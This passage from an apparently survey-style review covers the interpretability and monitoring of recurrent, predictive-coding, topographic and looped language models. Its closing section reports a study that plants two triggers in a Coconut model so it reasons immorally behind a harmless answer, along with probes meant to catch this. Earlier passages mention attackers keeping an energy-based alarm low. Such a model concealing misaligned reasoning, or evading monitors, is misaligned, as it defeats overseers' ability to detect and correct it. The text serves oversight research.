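The layer errors would be most useful to an overseer if they rose on inputs the network had not learned to handle. Whether they can do so depends on the direction of the predictions.

In a classifier trained from image to label, the label is no longer fixed in normal use, so each layer can take the value that the previous layer predicts. Every error is then zero, and so is the energy, whether the input is a familiar photograph or random static. Pinchetti and colleagues therefore compute the answer with one ordinary forward pass. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses this equivalence to switch a model between backpropagation and predictive coding training. Because the errors are present only during training, a model trained by predictive coding is as easy or as hard to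 inspect as any other network of the same design.

A monitor can bring the prediction errors back by fixing a candidate label at the output and letting the layers settle, but the resulting energy may add little information beyond the output itself. In the earlier example with its direction reversed, the image predicts a hidden value of 1, the hidden unit predicts an output of 2, and the candidate label is 3. Before settling, the energy equals the output error, ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5. After settling, it is 0.1, which is 0.5 divided by 1 + 2². The divisor depends only on the weight, which is 2 here, so it is 5 for every image. Innocenti and colleagues build on a general version of this result, in which the settled energy of a linear network is a rescaled output error. In a nonlinear network, the scaling can differ between images, and the energy could then carry extra information.

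There is a little evidence that a predictive coding network's energy can help identify unfamiliar inputs. In an appendix, Pinchetti and colleagues report that it did so better than the usual class probabilities. They tested this only with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and telling digits from other images is much easier than noticing an unusual road scene.

Networks that predict downwards, towards the image, are better suited to flagging attacks because the input stays fixed and the errors do not vanish. In Ganjidoost and Orchard's network, the energy rose while they held the input to an attacked image and fell when they released it. They use this to explain how the network cleans the image. To use the energy to detect attacks, they would have to compare it with the energy for clean images and report how often a given threshold catches an attack and how often it flags a clean image.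 Choksi and colleagues also use the errors to update the network rather than to flag doubtful images. Their published reconstruction distances measure how far each result is from the clean original, which a deployed system would not have.

Such an alarm would face several difficulties. An adversarial attack alters the pixels so little that the error at the image may barely change, so the alarm would have to rely on errors in higher layers. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for a change that produces the wrong label while keeping the energy low, much as an attacker can target a recurrent network's stopping rule. Timing the energy reading is also hard in deep networks. Innocenti and colleagues warn that the updates can become very small while the state is still far from settled, so a monitor that waits for the activity to stop changing may record the wrong errors.

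A large error would show where the network's predictions failed, but usually not why. At the lowest layer, a person could view the error as a picture and see that the mismatch is around a dog's ear and not in the background. Higher up, the error is a list of differences between units that have no agreed meaning, and a person would need probes or similar tools to interpret it, as in any other network. Even the picture may have little to do with the network's decision. In Predify, the feedback layers learned to reconstruct images without using labels, so the network can reconstruct a chihuahua quite accurately and still classify it as a microwave.

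## Local wiring and lateral inhibition: designs meant to be easier to read

Some researchers borrow from biology specifically to make networks easier to read, whereas VOneNet was designed for robustness and most research on recurrence and predictive coding aims at accuracy or at explaining the brain. They usually start from the importance of a neuron's location in the brain. Neighbouring neurons tend to do related things, and longer connections take more energy, space and time. In an ordinary fully connected layer, reordering the units along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, so nothing in training brings related units together.

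A tidy diagram of a spatially ordered network may not help anyone predict what the network will do, though papers often present such diagrams as evidence of interpretability. A real test is to give a person or an automated tool a task, such as finding the units behind a behaviour or predicting the effect of deleting them, and check whether they do it better on this network than on a matched control.

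### Charging a network for its wiring

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, proposed Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which penalises long connections. They stack the layers one above another and give each neuron a position x between 0 and 1 along its layer. A connection between neuron j and neuron k in the next layer then has the length

dⱼₖ = A · |xⱼ − xₖ| + h

where h is the distance between layers and A sets how much sideways distance counts. The training loss becomes

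L = L₀ + λ ( Σ dⱼₖ |wⱼₖ| + h Σ |bₖ| )

L₀ is the ordinary prediction loss, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection, bₖ is the constant that neuron k adds to its input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With A = 2 and h = 0.1, the penalty per unit of weight is 0.1 for a connection straight up to the next layer and 1.1 for one that also crosses half the layer. Setting A to zero leaves the standard L1 penalty, which penalizes all connections at the same rate and shrinks many of them to nearly zero.

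Gradient descent can leave a useful neuron far from the neurons it connects to. Every 200 training steps, BIMT therefore tries swapping the most strongly connected neurons with others in the same layer, and makes the swaps that shorten the wiring most. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so a swap changes the length of the connections but not the network's output.

In one task, the network received four numbers and had to compute both x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The two formulas share no inputs, and after BIMT the diagram split into two separate parts, one for each formula. In another task, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It developed three modules, and deleting any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The diagram made the modules easy to find but didn't show how they work together. Liu and colleagues compare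 them to voters in a majority vote, but a majority vote among three would usually survive the loss of one voter, so each module more likely supplies evidence that the others lack.

BIMT lowered accuracy on MNIST only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy stayed at 100% on three smaller classification tasks. Errors on the formulas grew more in relative terms, in one case about elevenfold, but remained small. Adding noise of about one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the later connections. As with the Continuous Thought Machine, an explanation of one trained network may therefore not fit another trained in almost the same way.

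Besides looking at the diagrams, Liu and colleagues wrote out several of the trained networks as short formulas, which nobody could do with a dense network. However, they did not ask other people to try, or compare the effort with what networks trained with only an L1 penalty would require. Their networks were also small enough to draw in full.

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an automated tool to search small MNIST classifiers for a circuit, a subnetwork responsible for one ability. While the network processed an image of a 3, the tool replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with that neuron's activity for an image of an 8. It kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. Since an 8 has closed loops and a 3 does not, Nainani took the resulting circuit to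 be a circle detector. A similar search looked for a circuit that detects straight lines. The output gap in the table is the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's, so a lower number is better.

| Training | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Connections in circle circuit (%) | Search time, circles (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7 | 95.4 |
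| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5 | 94.3 |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement in the output gap came from the L1 penalty, which is not brain-inspired. BIMT improved the gap further on circles but made no clear difference on lines, and it shortened the search by less than 2%. But its circuits had about a third as many connections, which should make them easier to study. Training took much longer, though, and needed about one and a half times the memory, mainly because of the swaps. Nainani compared only one trained network of each kind and did not check whether the neurons in the "circle" circuit actually respond to circles. Even so, this is a proper test of interpretability, and BIMT had a modest advantage on a very easy problem.

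### Understanding a mechanism and steering it

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, make a more general case for local designs. To explain a mechanism, researchers have to assign each function to a part of the system. This is hard in a dense network because it represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. Simpler models avoid the problem by limiting how many inputs interact. A generalised additive model, for example, computes

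y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

and anyone can plot each function f to see what its input contributes. Such models do well on small tables of data but badly on images and text, where the interactions matter. Seet and colleagues blame hardware for part of the trend towards dense networks, since graphics processors exchange data so quickly that dense connections are cheap. Slower links between more capable nodes would push designers towards local models.

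The argument uses "local" to mean both that few inputs interact and that connected parts are close together. An additive model is readable because few of its inputs interact, wherever its parts are. The brain's wiring is local in the spatial sense, yet nobody can read it. Seet and colleagues answer that biological neurons compute functions that human mathematics describes poorly. But that implies short wiring isn't enough to make a network readable, and making each node more capable could move the opaque part inside the nodes. The paper reports no experiments. It notes that the positions in BIMT aren't physical and that a penalty stands in for physical distance.

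The paper's distinction between interpretability and controllability is more useful for oversight. Doctors can change a person's behaviour by stimulating one part of the brain without being able to explain how that part works. Similarly, engineers can steer a language model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. Seet and colleagues expect this kind of control to be easier when functions have a definite location.

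Ordinary networks already allow some targeted steering, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a standard transformer, gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 that had clear descriptions into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. These neurons had no spatial layout. To improve on this, a local design would have to make such groups easier to find or cleaner to manipulate.

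### Maps inside language and vision models

Topographic networks borrow another feature of the cortex. Their designers place the units on a two-dimensional sheet and train neighbours to behave alike. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) did this with a small GPT-2-style language model. Its spatial loss for each layer is

SL = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlation between the activities of each pair of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is zero when the two lists match perfectly, with nearby units behaving alike and distant ones differently. Training minimises the usual next-word loss plus 2.5 times the spatial loss of every layer.

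TopoLM had distinct patches for nouns and verbs. The researchers measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random layout and 1 for a perfectly clustered one. TopoLM scored 0.48, and an ordinary model, identical but without the spatial loss, scored 0.11. After the researchers blurred the activity to imitate a brain scan, TopoLM scored 0.81 and the ordinary model 0.60, so the blur alone produced much of the apparent order in the ordinary model. TopoLM scored lower than the ordinary model on a grammar test (71% against 76%) but higher on a set of language-understanding tasks (68% against 65%).

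The patches are tidier, but the model was trained with a loss that nearly requires this. Rathi and colleagues wanted to explain the layout of the brain's language areas, and they did not test whether anyone could use the map to predict or correct the model. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) describes a topographic language model built partly for interpretability. It reports that different categories of sentence still activated largely the same units, as in ordinary models, and that the dimensions of the map "were not easily interpreted".

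In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained topographic vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes, using a penalty from *TopoNets* (2025) that makes neighbouring units' weights similar. For each of 20 randomly chosen classes, they took the 16 neurons that responded most strongly and copied their activity into the network while it processed a different image. In ordinary networks, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random neurons. In strongly topographic networks, the ratio was 2.79. Individual neurons were no more selective, scoring 0.236 against 0.234 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

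A higher ratio means a small set of neurons has more influence, which should help someone trying to trace or change a decision. But the researchers chose the neurons by activity, not location, and those neurons were only 6% closer together than in the ordinary networks, so an inspector with only the map would have had trouble finding them. The very small p-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats 20 classes in each of three networks as 60 independent cases. A comparison of the three networks themselves gave p = 0.08.

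Ranka and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a combination of learned features. The topographic networks needed 11% fewer active features. However, differences in accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in that number across all the networks, so part of the reduction may be due to the topographic networks' slightly lower accuracy.

The most direct attempt to steer by location is Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They fine-tuned an existing model for images, sound and text to arrange all its units on one sheet. Clusters emerged for faces, speech and other categories, and stimulating or suppressing a cluster biased or impaired the matching kind of perception. This shows that the clusters affect perception, but to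 show that the layout helps with steering, researchers would have to manipulate the same number of face-selective units in the version fine-tuned without the spatial loss and find a weaker or less specific effect.

### ConwayNet

Lateral inhibition is the suppression of a neuron by its neighbours, which in the eye sharpens the contrast at edges. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, use the term loosely for a rule that can also excite a unit. They took it from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. After a layer has computed its output as usual, the rule adjusts each unit:

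y = (1 − z) · B(m) + z · S(m)

Here z is the unit's own activity, scaled from 0 to 1, and m is the average activity of the eight surrounding positions in the layer's input. B, for birth, is high when m is near 5/8, and S, for survival, is high when m is near 3/8. An inactive unit switches on when about five neighbours are active, and an active unit stays on when about three are. An isolated speck has no active neighbours, so both terms are close to zero and the rule removes it. A further step rescales the result. Training cannot change the rule, so the network has to learn to work with it.

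In a ten-layer fully connected network for MNIST, the activity became much smoother. The share of its variation in coarse patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.96, and the outline of the digit stayed visible in the early layers. Independently trained networks also matched unit for unit. Averaging the weights of five of them produced a network with 88.8% accuracy, while averaging five ordinary networks produced one with chance accuracy. An inspector could therefore apply some of what they learned about one such network to another. In convolutional networks, however, the match did not extend beyond the first layer.

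The best evidence concerns saliency maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for the correct class. In a convolutional network with the rule, the effect per pixel was about 13 times as strong on the digit as off it, compared with 3 times in the ordinary network. If such a map reflects what the network relies on, replacing digit pixels with noise should lower accuracy more than replacing the same number of background pixels. The table shows accuracy after each change, in percent.

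| Network | Noise on the digit | Noise on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 74.4 | 67.0 |
| Convolutional, with the rule | 60.5 | 96.3 |
| Fully connected, with the rule | 85.3 | 79.8 |

The convolutional network with the rule passed the test. The fully connected one failed, although its saliency map also highlighted the digit. That map reflected the sensitivity built into the rule, so anyone who trusted it would have been wrong about what the network was using. The convolutional result also needs caution, because a rule that deletes isolated specks will protect a network from noise on an empty background.

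Cohen and Gilmore also tried a much simpler rule that mixes a blurred copy of the input into each layer's output. On noisy images, the convolutional network scored 76.4% without any rule, between 87.2% and 90.9% with a strong blur, and 91.7% with the Game of Life rule. Blurring therefore explains most of the gain in robustness. Blurring did not make the saliency maps focus on the digit, so this effect seems to depend on the particular rule.

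The rule lowered accuracy on clean MNIST images by about one percentage point for the convolutional network and by up to five for the fully connected network. It may not transfer easily to larger models, since putting a single ordinary convolution before the first use of the rule removed the focus on the digit. Cohen has applied for a patent on the method. The noise test was a real check on the maps, but nobody has yet tested whether seeing them helps people predict the network's mistakes.

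### Biological safeguards around an AI agent

Some developers build biologically inspired mechanisms into the software that surrounds a model. Banu's *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (May 2026) compared three such mechanisms in Operon, a framework for AI agents, with simple alternatives and with versions that lacked part or all of the mechanism.

One mechanism rations an agent's computing budget much as a cell rations energy, refusing unimportant operations when the budget runs low. Under bursts of heavy demand, it completed all the critical operations, while a plain counter completed 39.8% of them. The priority rule justified its added complexity, but an additional controller modelled on cell growth did not. Without that controller, the system still completed every critical operation, and it completed slightly more operations overall when demand rose gradually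 (99.6% against 97.9%). The plain counter was a weak baseline because it had no priorities and its budget never refilled.

Another mechanism copies quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a signal and act together once enough of it has built up. Each agent adds to a shared signal according to how suspicious it is, and the signal fades over time. With 40% of the agents compromised, the mechanism detected the problem 71% to 87% of the time, and it raised no false alarms when none were compromised. Letting any single agent raise the alarm caught almost everything but gave false alarms 5% to 18% of the time. A majority vote detected almost nothing, as expected when the compromised agents are a minority. Quorum sensing beat the alternatives tested, but a threshold on the average suspicion score would be a fairer comparison and might do as well. In this simulation, that average would be about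 0.15 with no compromised agents and 0.41 with 40% compromised.

The third mechanism detects stuck agents by combining how repetitive an agent's messages are with how uncertain the agent is, because an agent that repeats itself with confidence may have finished. When the software could compare the meaning of messages, this method correctly recognised 96% of such harmless cases, against 2% for a detector that measured only repetition. The simple detector caught more exact loops (94% against 57%), and it was also more accurate overall when random numbers replaced the comparison of meanings. The extra complexity is worthwhile only if the messages are compared well and false alarms are a serious problem.

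Banu ran these three comparisons as simulations without calling a language model. Such safeguards can limit the damage from a faulty agent or alert its operators, but they don't make the agent's network any easier to read.

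## Huginn and Coconut: reading reasoning that is not written down

Engineers have built recurrence into language models in two ways. A looped transformer reruns its layers for each token. A Coconut-style model feeds its last hidden vector back as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed back a word. In both, some of the reasoning can happen without being written as text, and an overseer has to read vectors of numbers to follow it.

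### Loops in depth and loops in sequence

A looped transformer first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of L layers, written M, then processes the vectors T times, where T is the loop count, and an output layer turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, write this as a composition:

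F⁽ᵀ⁾ = head ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ emb, with M appearing T times

The sign ∘ means that the function on its left takes the result of the function on its right. Many designs repeat only some of their layers. The effective depth, which is the number of layers a token passes through, is then

L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

Ouro-2.6B, a model from ByteDance, loops its whole stack of 48 layers four times, so its effective depth is 4 × 48 = 192 layers. Huginn-3.5B, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has two fixed layers at the start, four looped layers in the middle and two fixed layers at the end. With 32 loops, it stores 8 layers but computes 4 + 32 × 4 = 132. *LoopCD* (2026) describes this gap as the difference between parameter depth and computational depth. Effective depth limits how many dependent steps the model can take between two written tokens, but it does not measure how many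 useful steps the model takes.

The two models also differ in how the prompt reaches the loop. In Ouro, the prompt enters once, and each later loop receives only the state from the previous one. Huginn starts each token from random numbers and receives the prompt again at every loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop.

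Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, loops along the sequence instead:

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the prompt, F is the whole transformer and hₜ is the final-layer vector at the latest position. An ordinary model uses hₜ to choose a word and feeds in that word's embedding, losing whatever else hₜ contained. Coconut feeds in hₜ itself, so g leaves it unchanged. In CODI, a related model, g is a small network. After a fixed number of these latent steps, usually six in the experiments below, the model goes back to writing words.

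Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts by writing every step, and training replaces the written steps with latent ones, one at a time. CODI trains two versions together, one that writes its reasoning and one that reasons latently, and brings their hidden states closer at a key token. Huginn's training scores only the final output, so nothing trains its loops to follow the steps a person would write.

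### Tracking a sum through Huginn

The usual way to read a hidden vector is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a vector from the middle of the computation:

z = norm(s) · W

The vector is s, norm rescales it to a standard size, W is the output matrix and z holds one score per token. Suppose the rescaled vector is (1.2, 0.7), and W uses the first number as the score for "6" and the second as the score for "7". The model would then favour "6" if it had to answer at that point. The lens needs no training, but it can misread a vector that the model stores in some other form. A probe can find information that the output layer does not use, but researchers need labelled examples to train one.

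*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to look for hidden reasoning in Huginn. It also used a "coda lens", which sends the vector through Huginn's two final layers before the output layer. Huginn had to solve problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and give only the answer. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the lens's ranking of possible next tokens before the final answer, 7, does.

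Lu and colleagues ran 16 loops and averaged the ranks over 67 problems that Huginn had solved correctly. Both averages climbed quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the two changed places in most examples. This might mean that Huginn re-evaluates its answer, but they did not investigate it further. They conclude that there is little evidence of a readable latent chain of thought.

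The readings also depended heavily on the layer and the lens. The table shows the five highest-ranked tokens for the same two hidden vectors.

| Looped layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Someone using only the logit lens would think Huginn stopped doing arithmetic at the fourth layer of every loop. Lu and colleagues therefore tracked the ranks at the third layer with the logit lens and at the fourth with the coda lens.

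Huginn was a weak test case because it answered only 19% of these simple problems correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, then stayed flat up to 256. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under flexible marking. The lenses may have revealed few hidden steps because Huginn took few. That is reassuring about Huginn, which evidently needs to write in order to reason, but the result may not hold for a more capable looped model.

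### Blank readings and blind spots

A later instrument, the Jacobian lens, allows for the possibility that a hidden vector is not yet in the form the output layer reads. It estimates how a small change in the vector h_v at one point changes the vector h_t at a later one, averaged over many texts:

J = E[ ∂hₜ / ∂hᵥ ]

Multiplying h_v by J estimates what h_v contributes later, and the output layer can decode that estimate. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro and Huginn on 1,000 passages. A lens worked over about two loops in Huginn, but only within a single loop in Ouro.

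Wang and Reid asked Ouro for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, a question that requires the concept "Italy" without mentioning it. Separate lenses found Italy in both the second and third loops, but a map from the second loop to the third lost it. Ouro is trained so that its output layer can read the state at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop translates its results into that readable form and the next loop re-encodes them. As a result, a lens aimed at the final output showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop found meaningful content from the second loop on. A lens can therefore miss content that is present, which weakens the negative result from 2025.

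The output layer itself also misses some of what the loop carries forward. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call this a readout blind spot. Their example is the length of the hidden vector. Because norm rescales every vector to a standard size, making s ten times longer changes nothing in the logit lens. The loop, however, keeps the length:

Hₖ₊₁ = Hₖ + B(norm(Hₖ))

B is the change the layers compute. If H becomes a thousand times longer while B stays the same size, each loop turns the vector only about a thousandth as far, so later loops hardly affect the prediction.

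Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million weights and scored the prediction after every loop. The average length of the models' internal vectors still grew to 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger one. Penalizing length directly kept it to 17 and 22. The growth did not hide any reasoning, since resetting each vector to its length after the first loop barely changed the predictions. But the experiment shows that a quantity can change by orders of magnitude inside a loop while every reading through the output layer looks normal. A monitor that decodes each loop into words should therefore also record the raw vectors.

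### When a looped model commits to an answer

Olszowiec and colleagues read eight looped models after every loop and recorded when the top-ranked token stopped changing. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had settled after the first loop. In LoopUS, a carry-loop model, only 33% had settled after one loop but 96% had after two. Only Huginn was gradual, with 33% settled after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so early settling does not show that the later loops do nothing for the few tokens where a decision is made. The top-ranked token did not change noticeably more often on harder mathematics problems.

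The later loops did not always make the model's confidence more accurate either, and the same was true of extra steps in the recurrent image classifiers. The researchers measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on the tokens of the prompt, where the correct next token is known. In the two versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning, ECE rose from 0.13–0.14 after the first loop to 0.18–0.21 after the sixth. Ouro was trained with four loops, so the last two went beyond its training, but ECE in these versions was already rising before then. In the base versions, accuracy peaked at the third or fourth loop.

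A small model built for multi-step questions behaved differently. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped transformer with 30 million weights on 2,000 invented facts, then asked questions that required chaining up to ten of them. The right answer first ranked top at a median of loop 1 for questions needing one fact and loop 4 for those needing ten. Its score rose abruptly, typically gaining at least 6.4 relative to the closest competing answer in a single loop, which multiplies the odds between them by about 600.

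The model answered nearly all of these questions correctly, but the intermediate facts never appeared in the vocabulary readings at any loop. This is more worrying than Huginn, because this model certainly did combine facts. An overseer could see when it reached its answer and roughly how hard the question was, but not the intermediate steps. However, the readings came only from the end of each loop, and a model that chains ten facts in four loops must often handle more than one per loop. Readings from layers within each loop, or a trained probe, might recover some of the steps. Lam-Muir also tested only two training runs, both with the same random seed.

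### Hidden arithmetic in Coconut and CODI

The hidden steps of Coconut-style models look much easier to read. For *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. In one problem, a woman spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. When the researchers applied the output layer to Coconut's latent steps, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, the same results a person would write down.

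To test this at scale, the researchers searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent step for a complete correct solution. They found one for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. Solutions to other problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so chance matches do not explain the high rates. Most of the models stored only the result of each step, and the high rates depend on letting the search take the other numbers from the question. Without this, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models.

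An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built candidate solutions from the decoded numbers and checked each step by editing the prompt. For example, if the prompt is changed so that the woman solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 40. When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, they found a solution in which every step passed at least one of three such checks 93% of the time, and all three 67% of the time. They succeeded much less often for wrong answers, so a failed reconstruction could warn an overseer that the answer may be wrong.

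Much of this readability probably comes from the training. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, with latent steps taking the place of written ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation, since the output layer of a looped model trained on written steps recovered the correct reasoning token 70.9% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn latent reasoning without such examples may be harder to read, which is consistent with the results for Huginn and Lam-Muir's model.

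### Visible patterns without the supposed mechanism

A number that can be read from a model's internal state may play no part in producing its answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* with a control model that went through Coconut's training but had learned filler vectors in place of the fed-back ones. The control had the same number of extra positions but no recurrence.

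Earlier researchers had noticed that Coconut's latent steps spread probability over several branches of a logic puzzle and then narrowed to the right one, which they interpreted as a parallel search. The control produced the same pattern, so feeding vectors back cannot be the cause. In arithmetic, intermediate results could be decoded from the control even more often than from CODI.

The researchers then removed the latent steps and measured accuracy again, in percent. All the models are versions of GPT-2 Small.

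| Model | Logic puzzles, normal | Logic puzzles, steps removed | Arithmetic, normal | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Filler control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The supposed search was unnecessary for solving the puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same in their models. When they trained a model that answers immediately on the same data, the advantage of latent reasoning on such puzzles almost vanished. The latent steps clearly mattered in arithmetic, however.

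Removing a component can mislead, because a model may fall back on another route to the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore also copied activity between runs. They ran the model on one problem, ran it on another with a different answer, and then repeated the second run with the latent steps from the first. The effect of the copied steps is

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

KL measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the first run. If the distance is 4 without copying and 1 with it, IE is 0.75, meaning the copied steps restored three quarters of the original behaviour. On the puzzles, IE was close to zero for every model. On arithmetic, copying all the latent steps together restored the original behaviour better than copying the prompt's activity did, for both Coconut and CODI.

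Even on the puzzles, the hidden steps could affect Coconut's answer. The answer was most sensitive to a few directions in the model's latent vectors, and when the researchers strongly amplified those, it changed far more often than when they amplified random directions. A monitor therefore can't ignore hidden steps just because the model works without them.

Aswal and colleagues recommend treating latent steps as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Their results leave the arithmetic readings plausible but incomplete, because the latent vectors affect the answer and contain readable numbers, but those numbers might not be what affects the answer. A decisive test on the crossword problem would change only the part of a vector that encodes 30, so that it encodes 50, and check whether the answer changes from 70 to 90.

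### A search that survives causal tests

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, came closer to such a test. They trained five versions of one four-layer model to decide which of two items can be reached from a starting point by following links. They trained these versions on chains of three to six links and tested them on chains of seven to twelve. One version answered directly, one wrote out a proof, one had filler positions, and two had latent steps. The two with latent steps learned to use them without seeing worked solutions.

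All but the direct version did well on short chains. The latent versions did best on long chains, and the version with written reasoning did worst. That version had learned to pick its first link partly by counting the other links into and out of each candidate. A reader of its proofs would see that it picked a wrong link, but not why.

To find out how the latent versions worked, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of puzzles by swapping two links at a chosen distance from the start, which reversed the correct answer. They then copied a latent vector from one puzzle's run into the other's. If the model searches outwards from the start, a swap near the start should affect the early vectors, and a distant swap should affect only the later ones. One version showed this pattern clearly, and copying the vectors across often reversed its answer.

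They also removed all but 8 of that version's 20 components from the recurrent steps. The remaining eight matched the full model's answer on 90.9% of new puzzles, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight. An explanation that predicts the effects of transplants and still holds after such pruning is much better supported than one based on a decoded word.

The search was clear in the version that had no access to the puzzle when it answered, so everything had to pass through the latent vectors. The pattern was weaker in the other latent version, which kept access to the puzzle. Forcing information through the hidden steps may therefore make them easier to explain, though the evidence comes from one toy task and a tiny model.

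*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which checks whether a reading leaves anything out. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, revises a whole block of text over several passes and carries vectors from one pass to the next. The researchers reduced the vector at each position to the information in its eight most likely tokens, and the model's benchmark scores did not fall. They also calculated the longest chain of computation that passes through nothing readable. It was 28.6 times as long as in ordinary Gemma 4 if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they count as readable. A large effective depth is therefore less of a problem when the states between passes can be read. However, DiffusionGemma's design pulls those vectors towards word embeddings, and neither Ouro nor Huginn has to keep its loop states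 in that form.

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding the snapshots, from algorithmic transparency, which means understanding the process that connects them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's decoded numbers are evidence of variable transparency, and Cheng and Zhang's circuit is evidence of algorithmic transparency.

### Misaligned reasoning behind a harmless answer

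For some kinds of monitoring, a reliable alarm would be enough even if nobody could explain the reasoning. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut version of GPT-2 on social dilemmas, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, and planted two triggers. Trigger T was meant to start immoral reasoning while leaving the answer harmless. Trigger O had no effect alone but caused a harmful answer when T was also present. The model's answers were moral 94.2% of the time with no trigger and 91.7% with T alone, but immoral 87.6% of the time with both.

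Ramjee trained probes on the latent vectors to tell runs with both triggers from runs with O alone. He then tested them on runs with T alone and runs with no trigger, whose answers look the same. The probe on the first latent step was right 89.4% of the time. Accuracy fell with each step, to 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor that checked only just before the answer would have missed nearly all of the signal.

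The experiment shows that a hidden state can contain a warning sign that is missing from the answer. But the probes may not have detected immoral reasoning. In both training and testing, the runs they had to flag were exactly those containing T, so a probe could succeed by detecting traces of the trigger. Such traces might also fade over six steps. Adding a meaningless token to some harmless runs, and checking that the probes still classify those runs as harmless, would help distinguish the two explanations.

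At 89.4% accuracy, the probe would also raise many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 were misaligned and the probe had the same error rate on aligned and misaligned runs, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more misaligned runs. The probe might still be useful for choosing which runs to examine more closely.

### Fewer parts, or the same parts doing different work

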